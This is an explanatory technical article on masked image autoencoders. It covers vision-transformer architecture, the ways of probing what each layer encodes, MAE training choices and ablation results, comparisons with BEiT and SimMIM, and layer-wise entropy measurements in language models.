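# Masked Image Autoencoders and What Their Layers Encode

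## Image transformers, pretraining and the ways to test a layer

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a neural network trained on unlabelled images to rebuild the hidden pixels of each image from the few pieces left visible. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the method the form that most later work starts from. Researchers mainly want the encoder, not the rebuilt images. The encoder is the large network that turns the visible pieces into vectors of numbers, which help with other tasks such as recognising objects or judging how far away they are. It is a stack of a dozen or more layers, and each layer produces its own set of vectors for the same image. Researchers still disagree about which set is the most useful and what the others contain.

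### Patches, tokens and blocks

The encoder is a vision transformer, an adaptation to images of the network design behind language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changed the language version as little as they could. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, one vector per word or part of a word, so their main job was to turn a picture into a sequence. They cut it into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels, with patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives

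$$N = HW/P^2$$

patches, which for a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel patches comes to 196. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. One learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps that list to a vector of length $D$, and this vector is the patch token.

The network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector that depends only on where the patch came from in the image. Without it, the input would be an unordered set of patches. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell from about 64% to 61% in a test with five labelled pictures per class from ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

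The sequence also gets a class token, an extra learned vector tied to no patch. Information from the patches flows into this token as it passes through the network, and its final state can represent the whole image. Another common way to get one vector per image is to average the patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two methods work about equally well once each has its own learning rate. However, they trained on labels, with a loss (the error that training reduces) that acted directly on the class token, whereas an MAE's loss scores only the hidden patches. Kaiming He and colleagues still included a dummy class token in their MAE so that a classifier could attach to it later, and they report that averaging works similarly well.

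The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. Papers use "block" and "layer" for the same thing. Each block does two things to a sequence $z$:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token. The attention step computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. It compares one token's query with all the keys and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^\top/\sqrt{D_h})$, where $D_h$ is the length of the query. That token then receives the weighted sum of all the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned matrices. The feedforward network (FFN) handles each token separately, so patches exchange information only in the attention step. The FFN widens the token with one linear map, applies a nonlinear function, and brings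 the result back to length $D$ with a second linear map.

The terms "$z +$" and "$z' +$" are residual connections, which make a block add to the tokens it receives instead of replacing them. A feature from an early block can therefore persist to the last block unless a later one cancels it, which is one reason to expect neighbouring blocks to encode similar information.

Three sizes of vision transformer are common in the literature. ViT-Base has 12 blocks, tokens of length 768 and 86 million parameters; ViT-Large has 24 blocks, tokens of length 1,024 and 307 million parameters; and ViT-Huge has 32 blocks, tokens of length 1,280 and 632 million parameters. In a name like ViT-L/16, the letter gives the size and the number gives the patch width in pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. In the early blocks, some heads attended across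 most of the image while others attended mainly to nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely.

### Pretraining without labels

Dosovitskiy and colleagues got their best results by pretraining on up to 303 million labelled images. Self-supervised pretraining takes its training signal from the images themselves, and two families of methods dominate it.

Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains the network to predict that part from the rest. The target can be the raw pixels, as in an MAE, or something computed from them, such as a discrete code or another network's features (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond*).

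The other family matches two views of one image, such as two random crops with altered colours. Contrastive training pulls the features of the two views together and pushes the features of different images apart. Self-distillation doesn't push different images apart, and instead trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's.

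The families also compute their losses from different outputs. DINO, the self-distillation method introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), computes its loss from the class token, so training builds a summary of the whole image. Masked prediction computes its loss patch by patch, which doesn't require a summary. This difference affects the results of several tests below that need one vector per image.

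### Tests that leave the network frozen

The oldest of the standard tests is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network, take the feature vector $h$ that it produces for each image, and train only a linear classifier on labelled examples:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Alain and Bengio compare linear probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without changing it. The measurement is the probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on. High accuracy means that flat boundaries in feature space separate the classes, but a layer with low accuracy may still contain the information needed to tell them apart. Alain and Bengio stress that no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet probes on later layers usually score higher. They illustrate this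 with a photograph of a lion and the same file written out in hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the photograph, but a person could not recognize the lion from them quickly enough to escape.

Linear probes differ in which features they use and whether they normalise them. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) averages the patch tokens of the last block. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) runs one probe on the patch average and another on the class token, and reports the higher score in its main table. For small transformers, *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) follows DINO's recipe and joins the class tokens of the last four blocks, so its score doesn't measure the final layer alone. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised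 Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 pretrained models with and without normalised features. Normalisation made no real difference to some models but raised the scores of others a great deal, with the largest gains for masked image models.

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test requires no training. Caron and colleagues store the features of all the training images, find the stored features closest to those of a new image, and let these neighbours vote on its label. Twenty neighbours worked best in most of their runs. They adopted the test because the results of linear probes and fine-tuning varied widely with settings such as the learning rate, and k-NN has few settings. Its weakness is that every feature dimension counts towards the distance, so a few large but irrelevant dimensions can mask useful ones that a linear probe would pick out through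 its weights. Marks and colleagues found that, with normalised features, k-NN and linear probes ranked their 26 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence that the two tests agree when comparing whole models, but it does not guarantee that they agree on the layers of one model.

Both tests need a single vector per image, and a plain average gives a patch of empty sky the same weight as a patch of the bird. An attentive probe learns the weights. In the notation of *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), with the patch tokens as the columns of a matrix $X$ and a learned query vector $q$,

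$$a = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top q), \qquad y = W X a$$

$a$ holds one weight per patch, and $y$ is the pooled vector that goes to a linear classifier. Most versions use many queries and join the results, and some add a whole transformer block. Models whose training shaped the patch tokens, such as MAEs, tend to gain the most from these probes.

The probe's extra capacity makes the score harder to interpret. A higher score may mean that the information was already in the patches or that the probe did part of the recognition itself, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Strong probes can also reduce the differences between models' scores. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a later DINO model, notes this for a four-layer attentive probe on video.

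These tests give little information about where things are in the picture, so researchers also apply a linear probe to each patch token separately. In semantic segmentation, the probe predicts what each patch shows. A common benchmark is ADE20K, which has 150 categories. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either one covers, computed for each category and then averaged. In depth estimation, the probe predicts distance from the camera, often on the indoor scenes of the NYUv2 dataset. The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) runs both tests on the encoder's final patch features.

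These probes make one prediction per patch, so they blur fine boundaries however good the features are. Many also read several blocks at once. *MIM-Refiner* (2024) feeds its segmentation probe the last, fifth-last, ninth-last and thirteenth-last blocks together, because this beat using the last four blocks for every model in its comparison. Such a score is fair for comparing models, but it does not show which block the information came from. *DINOv2* (2023) is more helpful because it reports depth-estimation results for both a one-layer probe and a four-layer probe.

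### Tests that train the network further

Full fine-tuning replaces the network's output layer with a classifier and continues training all the weights on labelled data. It gives the highest scores but is the least informative about what any one layer learned in pretraining. For DINO's ViT-B/16, *Attention, Please!* lists ImageNet accuracies of 76.1% by k-NN, 77.3% by linear probe, 77.8% by attentive probe and 82.8% after fine-tuning, the last using the original authors' recipe. He and colleagues reached 82.3% with a network of the same size that started from random weights, so most of the fine-tuned score comes from the labels.

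*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits the MAE paper with bringing fine-tuning back as the main measure, on the argument that linear probes poorly predict how a model will do after it is adapted to a new task. Marks and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet was also a weak guide to accuracy on other datasets, where several of their models performed quite differently despite having almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet.

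Partial fine-tuning trains only the last few blocks and keeps the rest frozen. He et al. treat it as a scale from a linear probe, where no blocks are tuned, to full fine-tuning, where all 24 blocks of a ViT-Large are tuned. If accuracy jumps when one block becomes trainable, the frozen blocks below it must already have supplied the information the classifier needed, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

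"Few-label" covers two tests. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use a linear probe with little data. They freeze the network and fit a linear map to a handful of images per class by regularised least squares, which is fast because it has an exact solution. In the other test, researchers fine-tune the whole network on 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels, and the result reflects how good the pretrained weights are as a starting point. Marks and colleagues found that the 10% version best predicted how models rank after fine-tuning on other datasets.

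### One test at every block

Any frozen test can be run on the output of every block to give a curve over depth. Alain and Bengio drew such a curve for ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at nearly every step. ResNet-50's training loss pushes its last layer towards exactly what the probe measures. An MAE's encoder is pretrained without labels, so its curve could have a different shape.

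Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, express the curve as a gain over the last block:

$$g(\ell) = \mathrm{acc}(\ell) - \mathrm{acc}(100)$$

where $\ell$ is relative depth, the block's position as a percentage of the whole stack. A positive gain at 75% means that a block three quarters of the way up beats the final one. The largest gain on a curve can never be negative, since the last block is itself a candidate, and finding it means looking at the test scores first. Small gains therefore deserve some suspicion. Odonnat and colleagues call the maximum an "oracle" value for this reason.

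They also probed eight points inside each block, across 15 vision models (no MAE among them) and 18 datasets. The best result came from the activation inside the feedforward network in 64.8% of the 270 model-dataset pairs, and from the block's output, where most studies probe, in only 5.9%. Which layer is found to be best therefore depends partly on where in the layer the probe is placed.

Researchers have explained the results of such tests on MAEs in four ways. Some hold that the features improve all the way to the last layer. Others think the last encoder blocks do part of the work of the decoder, the small network that turns vectors back into pixels. A third group attributes the results to the training target, arguing that pixels are the wrong thing to predict. A fourth group says the useful information is there but simple probes miss it.

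## How a masked autoencoder is trained

All four explanations start from how an MAE is trained, and two of them depend specifically on the small decoder and the pixel target.

Networks were trained to reconstruct images before transformers existed. An ordinary autoencoder passes an image through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, which mostly teaches the network to compress. The denoising autoencoder of 2008 was trained to restore small pictures of handwritten digits after up to half of their pixels had been wiped out. In 2016 the context encoder was trained to fill in large regions cut out of photographs, which it could not do by copying nearby pixels. Zhang and colleagues trace this history in their survey and describe how interest faded once contrastive training began to perform better, from 2018. At about the same time BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, made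 masked prediction the standard way to pretrain on text.

Early attempts to apply BERT's method to images had limited success. iGPT, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of pixels, used about a hundred times as much computation as contrastive training, and its 1.4-billion-parameter version reached only 69.0% in a linear probe. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-Base to predict the average colour of hidden patches and reached 79.9% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Results improved in June 2021, when Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, trained a ViT-Base to predict a discrete code for each hidden patch and reached 83.2%, against 82.8% for DINO. He and colleagues released the MAE that November, a week before Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described a very similar design in *SimMIM*.

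### One image, step by step

A masked autoencoder with a ViT-Large encoder converts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 196 patch tokens in the usual way, except that its position embeddings are sine and cosine patterns instead of learned vectors.

The program then masks the image by shuffling its 196 tokens at random, keeping the first 49 and deleting the other 147. This has the same effect as drawing patches at random without replacement, and it needs no special operations for sparse data. Every pass over the image uses a new shuffle.

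The encoder then runs its 24 blocks on only the 49 visible tokens and a class token. Since every token attends to every other, this cuts the number of patch pairs in each attention step from 196² = 38,416 to 49² = 2,401, a sixteenth as many.

The decoder processes all 196 positions. A linear layer first shortens the encoder's output vectors from 1,024 numbers to 512, the decoder's width. The program then appends 147 copies of the mask token, a single learned vector that stands for a missing patch, and reverses the shuffle to put every token back in its place. It adds position embeddings a second time because the 147 mask tokens would otherwise be identical, and since a transformer gives identical tokens identical outputs, the decoder would predict the same patch for all of them. The decoder is a small transformer, with 8 blocks by default, and its attention steps carry information from the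 visible tokens to the mask tokens. A last linear layer turns each token into 768 numbers, the predicted colours of its patch.

The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. With $M$ for the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ for the true values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ for the predicted ones,

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert_2^2$$

For this image, the loss averages 147 × 768 = 112,896 squared errors, and the network makes its predictions from only the 37,632 values in the visible patches. The loss excludes errors on visible patches, and the decoder's output is worse there than on the hidden ones.

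He and colleagues also tried a second target, which replaces $x_i$ in the loss with

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch's own 768 values. The difference is easiest to see on a patch of white wall. With raw pixels the network can predict one flat colour there and pay almost nothing, because the wall has so little contrast. With normalised pixels a flat guess costs about 1 on any patch, wall or fur, so faint detail counts as much as strong detail. The patch's overall brightness drops out of the target.

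Each training step uses a batch of 4,096 images. Kaiming He and colleagues trained for 800 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images) in most of their comparisons and 1,600 for their headline results. They then discarded the decoder and ran the encoder on whole images. The encoder now received 196 patches per image instead of 49, but, as in training, they were all real patches.

### Why only the hidden patches count

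Kaiming He and colleagues left visible patches out of the loss because scoring every pixel lowered accuracy by about half a point, not for any theoretical reason. Xie and colleagues also got better accuracy after fine-tuning when their network predicted only the masked area (82.8%) than when it had to reproduce the whole image (81.7%). In one run, Bao and colleagues removed the masking, so the network only had to produce the codes of patches it could see. It reached 81.7%, about the same as a network of that size without pretraining.

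A theory of the difference arrived in October 2026. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, study artificial data in which coordinate $i$ of each sample is

$$x_i = \sqrt{\beta/d}\;\lambda\, u_i + \sqrt{\gamma_i}\; z_i$$

The first term is a signal that all $d$ coordinates share. Its direction $u$ is the same in every sample, its strength $\lambda$ varies, and $\beta$ sets its overall strength. The second term is independent noise with variance $\gamma_i$ in coordinate $i$. The learner is the smallest possible autoencoder, with one hidden unit, and the question is whether its weights align with $u$.

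In the linear case the answer comes down to what the loss rewards. If $r$ is the direction of the weights, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the data and $\rho$ the masking ratio, the rewards are

$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\quad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each coordinate's variance. Plain reconstruction rewards the network for capturing this variance, so the weights can end up fitting one very noisy coordinate even though its noise carries no information about the others. Masking removes the diagonal, because a hidden coordinate can't help to predict itself, and leaves only the correlations between coordinates, which come from the shared signal. The factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ appears because a pair of coordinates contributes only when one is hidden and the other visible.

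Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, when the noise is uneven enough, the unmasked version fails to find $u$ at any fixed ratio of samples to dimensions, while the masked version succeeds once that ratio is large enough. When the noise is equal in every coordinate, their calculations predict no advantage for masking. The theorem explains well why prediction and reconstruction are different tasks. But a one-unit network has no depth, so we can't use it to learn where in a 24-block encoder the useful features end up.

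### What each choice does to the two scores

He et al. tested their design by changing one setting at a time in a ViT-L/16 and measuring each version's ImageNet accuracy, both with fine-tuning and with a linear probe on the encoder's output. By default, the decoder has 8 blocks and a width of 512, the targets are raw pixels, the images are randomly resized crops, and a random 75% of patches are hidden. Pre-training lasts 800 epochs.

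| Version | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Decoder of 1 block | 84.8 | 65.5 |
| Decoder of 2 blocks | 84.9 | 70.0 |
| Decoder of 4 blocks | 84.9 | 71.9 |
| Decoder of 12 blocks | 84.4 | 73.3 |
| Decoder width 128 | 84.9 | 69.1 |
| Decoder width 1,024 | 84.3 | 73.1 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder | 84.2 | 59.6 |
| Target: normalised pixels | 85.4 | 73.9 |
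| Target: 96 largest principal components of each patch | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| Target: BEiT's discrete codes | 85.3 | 71.6 |
| No augmentation | 84.0 | 65.7 |
| Fixed-size crops | 84.7 | 73.1 |
| Crops and colour changes | 84.3 | 71.9 |
| Blocks hidden, 50% | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Blocks hidden, 75% | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Grid: one patch in four kept | 84.0 | 66.0 |

The fine-tuned scores vary by less than three points, while the linear-probe scores vary by more than fourteen. The contrast is clearest in the decoder rows, where going from one block to eight adds eight points to the linear-probe score and leaves the fine-tuned score unchanged. He and colleagues reason that the last few layers of any autoencoder specialise in rebuilding pixels, which is of little use for recognition. A deep enough decoder, which is discarded after pre-training, can take on this specialisation, but with a shallow decoder some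 of it happens at the end of the encoder, where the linear probe takes its features. The effect doesn't show in the fine-tuned scores because fine-tuning can retrain those last blocks. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the scores measure only the encoder's final output and not the blocks below.

The fine-tuned and linear-probe scores can disagree. Predicting discrete codes instead of raw pixels raises the fine-tuned score by 0.4 points and lowers the linear one by 1.9. Narrowing the decoder to 128 numbers lowers the linear score by 4.4 points and leaves the fine-tuned score unchanged. He et al. attribute the disagreement to features that are strong but not linearly separable. They call the two scores largely uncorrelated, which is a little strong for their own table, where hiding 75% of the image in blocks gives the worst fine-tuned score and the second-worst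 linear one.

Linear probing accuracy climbs steadily from 54.6% to 73.5% as the masking ratio rises from a low value to 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy depends much less on the ratio, and ratios from 40% to 80% all work well. At every ratio tested, fine-tuning beat the 82.5% that the same network reached when trained from random weights. The best ratio is much higher than BERT's 15%. He and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy of images, since a network can often guess a lone missing patch from its neighbours.

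Adding mask tokens to the encoder's input is the most damaging change for the linear probe, lowering its accuracy by 13.9 points. He et al. attribute the loss to a mismatch between pretraining, where mask tokens make up three-quarters of the encoder's input, and later use on whole images, which contain none.

Normalised pixels are the best reconstruction target on both scores. Keeping only the 96 largest principal components of each patch removes fine detail and lowers both scores, so this detail seems to help training even though people can recognise a dog without it.

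**Augmentation.** Contrastive methods depend on heavy augmentation. Two well-known examples, BYOL and SimCLR, lose 13 and 28 points of accuracy when trained with crops alone. An MAE trained with no augmentation still fine-tunes to 84.0% accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that random masking takes the place of augmentation, since every new mask makes a new training example.

Medina Moreira and colleagues tested that suggestion by comparing autoencoders that draw a fresh mask each time with ones that keep a single mask per image throughout training. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ViT-Base did better with fresh masks when there was no random cropping or flipping. Adding cropping and flipping closed most of the gap, mainly by improving the fixed-mask version, because the same mask covers a different part of the picture after a new crop. With a suitable masking ratio, fresh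 masks without cropping or flipping came close to the usual recipe. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.8 points that cropping adds to the linear probe in He and colleagues' table, but the two experiments differ in model size, dataset and metric, with Medina Moreira and colleagues reporting top-five accuracy.

Masking random patches works better than masking blocks or a grid. Grid masking makes the task easier, which gives lower loss and sharper reconstructions, but the encoder learns worse features. Xie and colleagues similarly found that heavier prediction heads lowered both training loss and accuracy after fine-tuning. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the encoder.

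Random patches may not always be the best choice of mask. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* describes an MAE with a small ViT-S encoder in which Lowe and colleagues masked large rectangles instead of random patches and had the decoder fill in one rectangle at a time. The accuracy of a linear probe on the averaged patches rose from 44.8% to 51.2%, and that of an attentive probe rose from 65.1% to 66.0%. He and colleagues found the opposite effect when they masked blocks in a ViT-Large. The two experiments used different network sizes, block shapes and decoders, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

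### The cost of training

Leaving mask tokens out of the encoder also reduces the number of arithmetic operations in training by a factor of 3.3, according to He and colleagues. This is much less than the sixteenfold drop in attention pairs because most of the work in a ViT-Large at this image size is in the linear maps that act on each token separately. That work shrinks only fourfold, in proportion to the number of tokens. The decoder still processes all 196 positions, with about 9% of the encoder's computation per token. If a full pass through the encoder takes 1 unit of computation, the total falls from 1.09 to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, a ratio of 3.2, close to the reported figure.

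On 128 Google TPU-v3 cores, training a ViT-Large for 800 epochs took 42.4 hours with mask tokens in the encoder and 15.4 hours without them. Also using a one-block decoder cut the time to 11.6 hours. Training a ViT-Huge took 34.5 hours without mask tokens in the encoder, compared with an estimated 119.6 hours with them.

Comparing methods by epochs is misleading because the MAE encoder processes only a quarter of each image per epoch, while a contrastive method with two crops processes the equivalent of two whole images. He et al. therefore compared training time on the same hardware, where 1,600 epochs of MAE took 31 hours and 300 epochs of MoCo v3, a contrastive method, took 36 hours. Training a ViT-Large with MoCo v3 beyond 300 epochs brings no further gain, whereas MAE's linear-probe score was still rising at 1,600 epochs.

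### How BEiT and SimMIM differ

BEiT and SimMIM keep the full sequence of 196 positions in the encoder and put a mask token wherever a patch is missing. Neither has a substantial separate decoder, so the encoder itself has to turn the mask tokens into predictions.

| | MAE | SimMIM | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image hidden | 75% | 60% | about 40% |
| What the mask removes | random 16-pixel patches | random 32-pixel squares | rectangles of 16 or more patches |
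| Encoder input | visible patches | visible patches and mask tokens | visible patches and mask tokens |
| Predictor | 8-block transformer | one linear layer | one linear layer and softmax |
| Target | pixels | pixels | one of 8,192 codes per patch |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| ViT-Base, linear probe | 68.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |

BEiT needs a dictionary before it can start. Bao and colleagues took a ready-made one from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It is a discrete variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary and can rebuild the image from them. For a 224 × 224 image it gives 14 × 14 codes, one for each patch. The encoder reads the image with its mask tokens, $x^{M}$, and training maximises the probability of the correct code $z_i$ at each hidden position:

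$$\max \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} \log p(z_i \mid x^{M})\Big]$$

Bao and colleagues trained a ViT-Base this way for 800 epochs, which took about five days on 16 V100 GPUs. He and colleagues point out that the dictionary needs its own training stage, on 250 million images, and that running it takes 40% as many operations as running a ViT-Large.

The argument for predicting codes was that predicting pixels would waste the network's capacity on short-range patterns and fine detail. Bao and colleagues' test supported this. After 300 epochs of pre-training, the code version reached 82.9% accuracy when fine-tuned and a pixel version reached 81.0%. He and colleagues found a similar drop, from 85.2% to 83.5%, when they ran BEiT's software with a ViT-Large. In their own design, however, normalised pixels and codes perform about equally well. Xie and colleagues also found no drop with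 pixels (82.8%, against 82.7% for codes), although their encoder, like BEiT's, takes mask tokens. The drop therefore probably comes from something else in BEiT's setup, plausibly the masks. When Bao and colleagues hid patches in blocks instead of singly, accuracy rose by half a point with pixels but only a tenth of a point with codes, as one would expect if single hidden patches were too easy to fill in from their neighbours.

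SimMIM's loss is nearly the same as the MAE's, with absolute errors in place of squared ones:

$$L = \frac{1}{\Omega(x_M)}\lVert y_M - x_M\rVert_1$$

Here $y_M$ and $x_M$ are the predicted and true values in the masked area and $\Omega$ counts them. Xie and colleagues found that the choice between absolute and squared error hardly matters. Most of their tests used Swin, a transformer that merges patches into larger ones as it goes deeper. Swin doesn't work with He and colleagues' method of deleting the hidden patches. Xie and colleagues also measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Accuracy was best at distances of 10 to 20 pixels and lower at shorter and longer ones, presumably because the model can copy nearby pixels when the distance is short and can't predict the hidden ones when it is very long.

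Xie and colleagues preferred a single linear layer as the predictor. It reached 82.8% accuracy after fine-tuning, while a predictor as large as the encoder reached 82.5% and took 2.3 times as much compute to train. They compared the predictors only on fine-tuning accuracy, which barely changed when He and colleagues varied the depth of their decoder.

In linear probing, by contrast, the MAE leads SimMIM by 11 points. The real gap may be larger, because Xie and colleagues followed BEiT's practice and probed whichever intermediate layer of the ViT-Base scored best, while He and colleagues probed the encoder's output. On the other hand, the MAE trained for 1,600 epochs and SimMIM for 800, which may account for part of the lead. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gap arises because SimMIM's encoder has to represent the visible patches and predict the hidden ones at the same time, whereas the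 MAE leaves the prediction to its decoder.

### Accuracy then and now

After fine-tuning at 224 × 224 pixels, He and colleagues' best models reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-Base, 85.9% with a ViT-Large and 86.9% with a ViT-Huge. The same networks trained from random weights reached 82.3%, 82.6% and 83.1%, so the benefit of pretraining grew with model size. Fine-tuning the ViT-Huge at 448 × 448 pixels gave 87.8%, the highest at the time for a model trained on ImageNet alone. Linear probes on the three pretrained models gave 68.0%, 75.8% and 76.6%.

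These results are now out of date, especially those for frozen encoders. In 2026, Lowe and colleagues ran the same probes on many pretrained encoders. The MAE's ViT-L/16 scored 75.5% with a linear probe, in line with the original figure, and 79.5% with an attentive one. SimDINOv2, a descendant of DINO with the same model size, patch width and training images, scored 81.9% with the linear probe and 81.6% with the attentive one, after 100 epochs of training compared with the MAE's 1,600. DINOv2's ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% and 85.9%, but it isn't directly comparable because it learned from a larger dataset and a bigger teacher network, and its smaller patches give it 30% more tokens.

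The largest models score higher still. *DINOv3* gives a linear-probe accuracy of 88.4% for a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on images alone. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, which learned from images with captions, reach 89.1% and 89.3% in the same test. A frozen network with a linear classifier on top now beats the best fine-tuned MAE of 2021, using far more data and parameters and, in DINOv3's case, images of 512 × 512 pixels. The DINOv3 team also distilled the large encoder into smaller ones. *CanViT* (2026) lists 81.4% for the smallest, a ViT-S/16, also at 512 × 512 pixels, which is nearly five points above the linear probe of He and colleagues' ViT-Huge.

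## The view that features improve up to the last layer

On the simplest account of an MAE, features improve with every encoder block, so they should be taken from the encoder's output. The usual explanation is that training on hidden patches puts the best features at the end of the network, whereas autoregressive training, in which a network learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the earlier ones, puts them in the middle. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view, based on tests of every layer in several language models and seven image models, including an MAE.

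### Middle layers in language models

Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that learn to predict the next token of a text from the ones before it. Mamba learns the same task but replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token. BERT learns to fill in hidden words and attends to the whole text at once. The LLM2Vec models are Llama 3 networks that other researchers altered so that each token attends in both directions, then trained further to produce embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text.

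Skean and colleagues tested the output of each layer on 32 English tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. Ten are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six involve clustering related documents, four involve ranking candidate texts, and three involve judging whether two texts match.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The 410-million-parameter Pythia averaged 52.0 at its best layer and 45.5 at its last. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter LLM2Vec model, at 66.3 versus 63.9.

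BERT, the most similar of these models to an MAE, also gained from its middle layers, which counts against the explanation based on training objective. The language models' task scores don't distinguish masked from autoregressive training, but Skean and colleagues found that the two differ in how tokens spread out inside the network.

### Entropy as a measure of spread

Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each token of a text, taken from one layer. The matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the tokens' total size lies along each independent direction, and dividing them by their sum turns them into shares, $p_i = \lambda_i/\mathrm{tr}(K)$. The matrix-based entropy of order $\alpha$ is

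$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the ordinary Shannon entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

If four tokens of length 1 point in perpendicular directions, $K$ is the identity matrix, each share is 1/4, and the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the maximum for four tokens. If all four are identical, there is one non-zero eigenvalue and the entropy is 0. If three are identical and the fourth is perpendicular to them, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is about 0.56. The effective number of directions is then $e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$.

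The same example contradicts a theorem in Skean and colleagues' paper, which states that $e^{S_1}$ is never smaller than the effective rank, an older measure that applies the entropy formula to the singular values of $Z$. Here the singular values are $\sqrt{3}$ and 1, so the effective rank is 1.93, while $e^{S_1}$ is only 1.75. It seems the inequality should be reversed, but none of the measurements depends on it.

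The measure has two versions. Prompt entropy uses the tokens of a single text, as above. Dataset entropy averages each text's tokens into one vector, then measures how widely the vectors of many texts spread.

On passages from Wikipedia, Pythia's prompt entropy falls sharply in the middle layers. BERT's stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT has little need to discard information because it has access to every token at once, whereas autoregressive training pushes Pythia to filter out details that don't help predict the next token.

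Several further measurements fit the idea that Pythia's fall, or "valley", is something the network learns. The fall is deeper in larger models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It also deepens during training, when the middle layers change most and the earliest ones settle quickly. Texts full of repeated tokens have especially low entropy in the middle layers, as one would expect if those layers discard redundancy, while random tokens mainly raise the entropy of the early layers. Within a block, the outputs of attention and the feedforward network show only mild compression, and the fall appears after the residual connections.

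Skean and colleagues then tested whether such measures track usefulness by comparing six of them with the task scores across Pythia's layers. The six were the two entropies, a measure of how sharply the sequence of token vectors turns, and three measures of whether a network gives similar vectors to slightly garbled copies of the same text. Distance correlation, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1, was between 0.76 and 0.86. These values are less impressive than they look, because the 410-million-parameter Pythia has only 24 layers, and almost any quantity that changes smoothly and reverses direction near the middle will correlate with a score that does the same.

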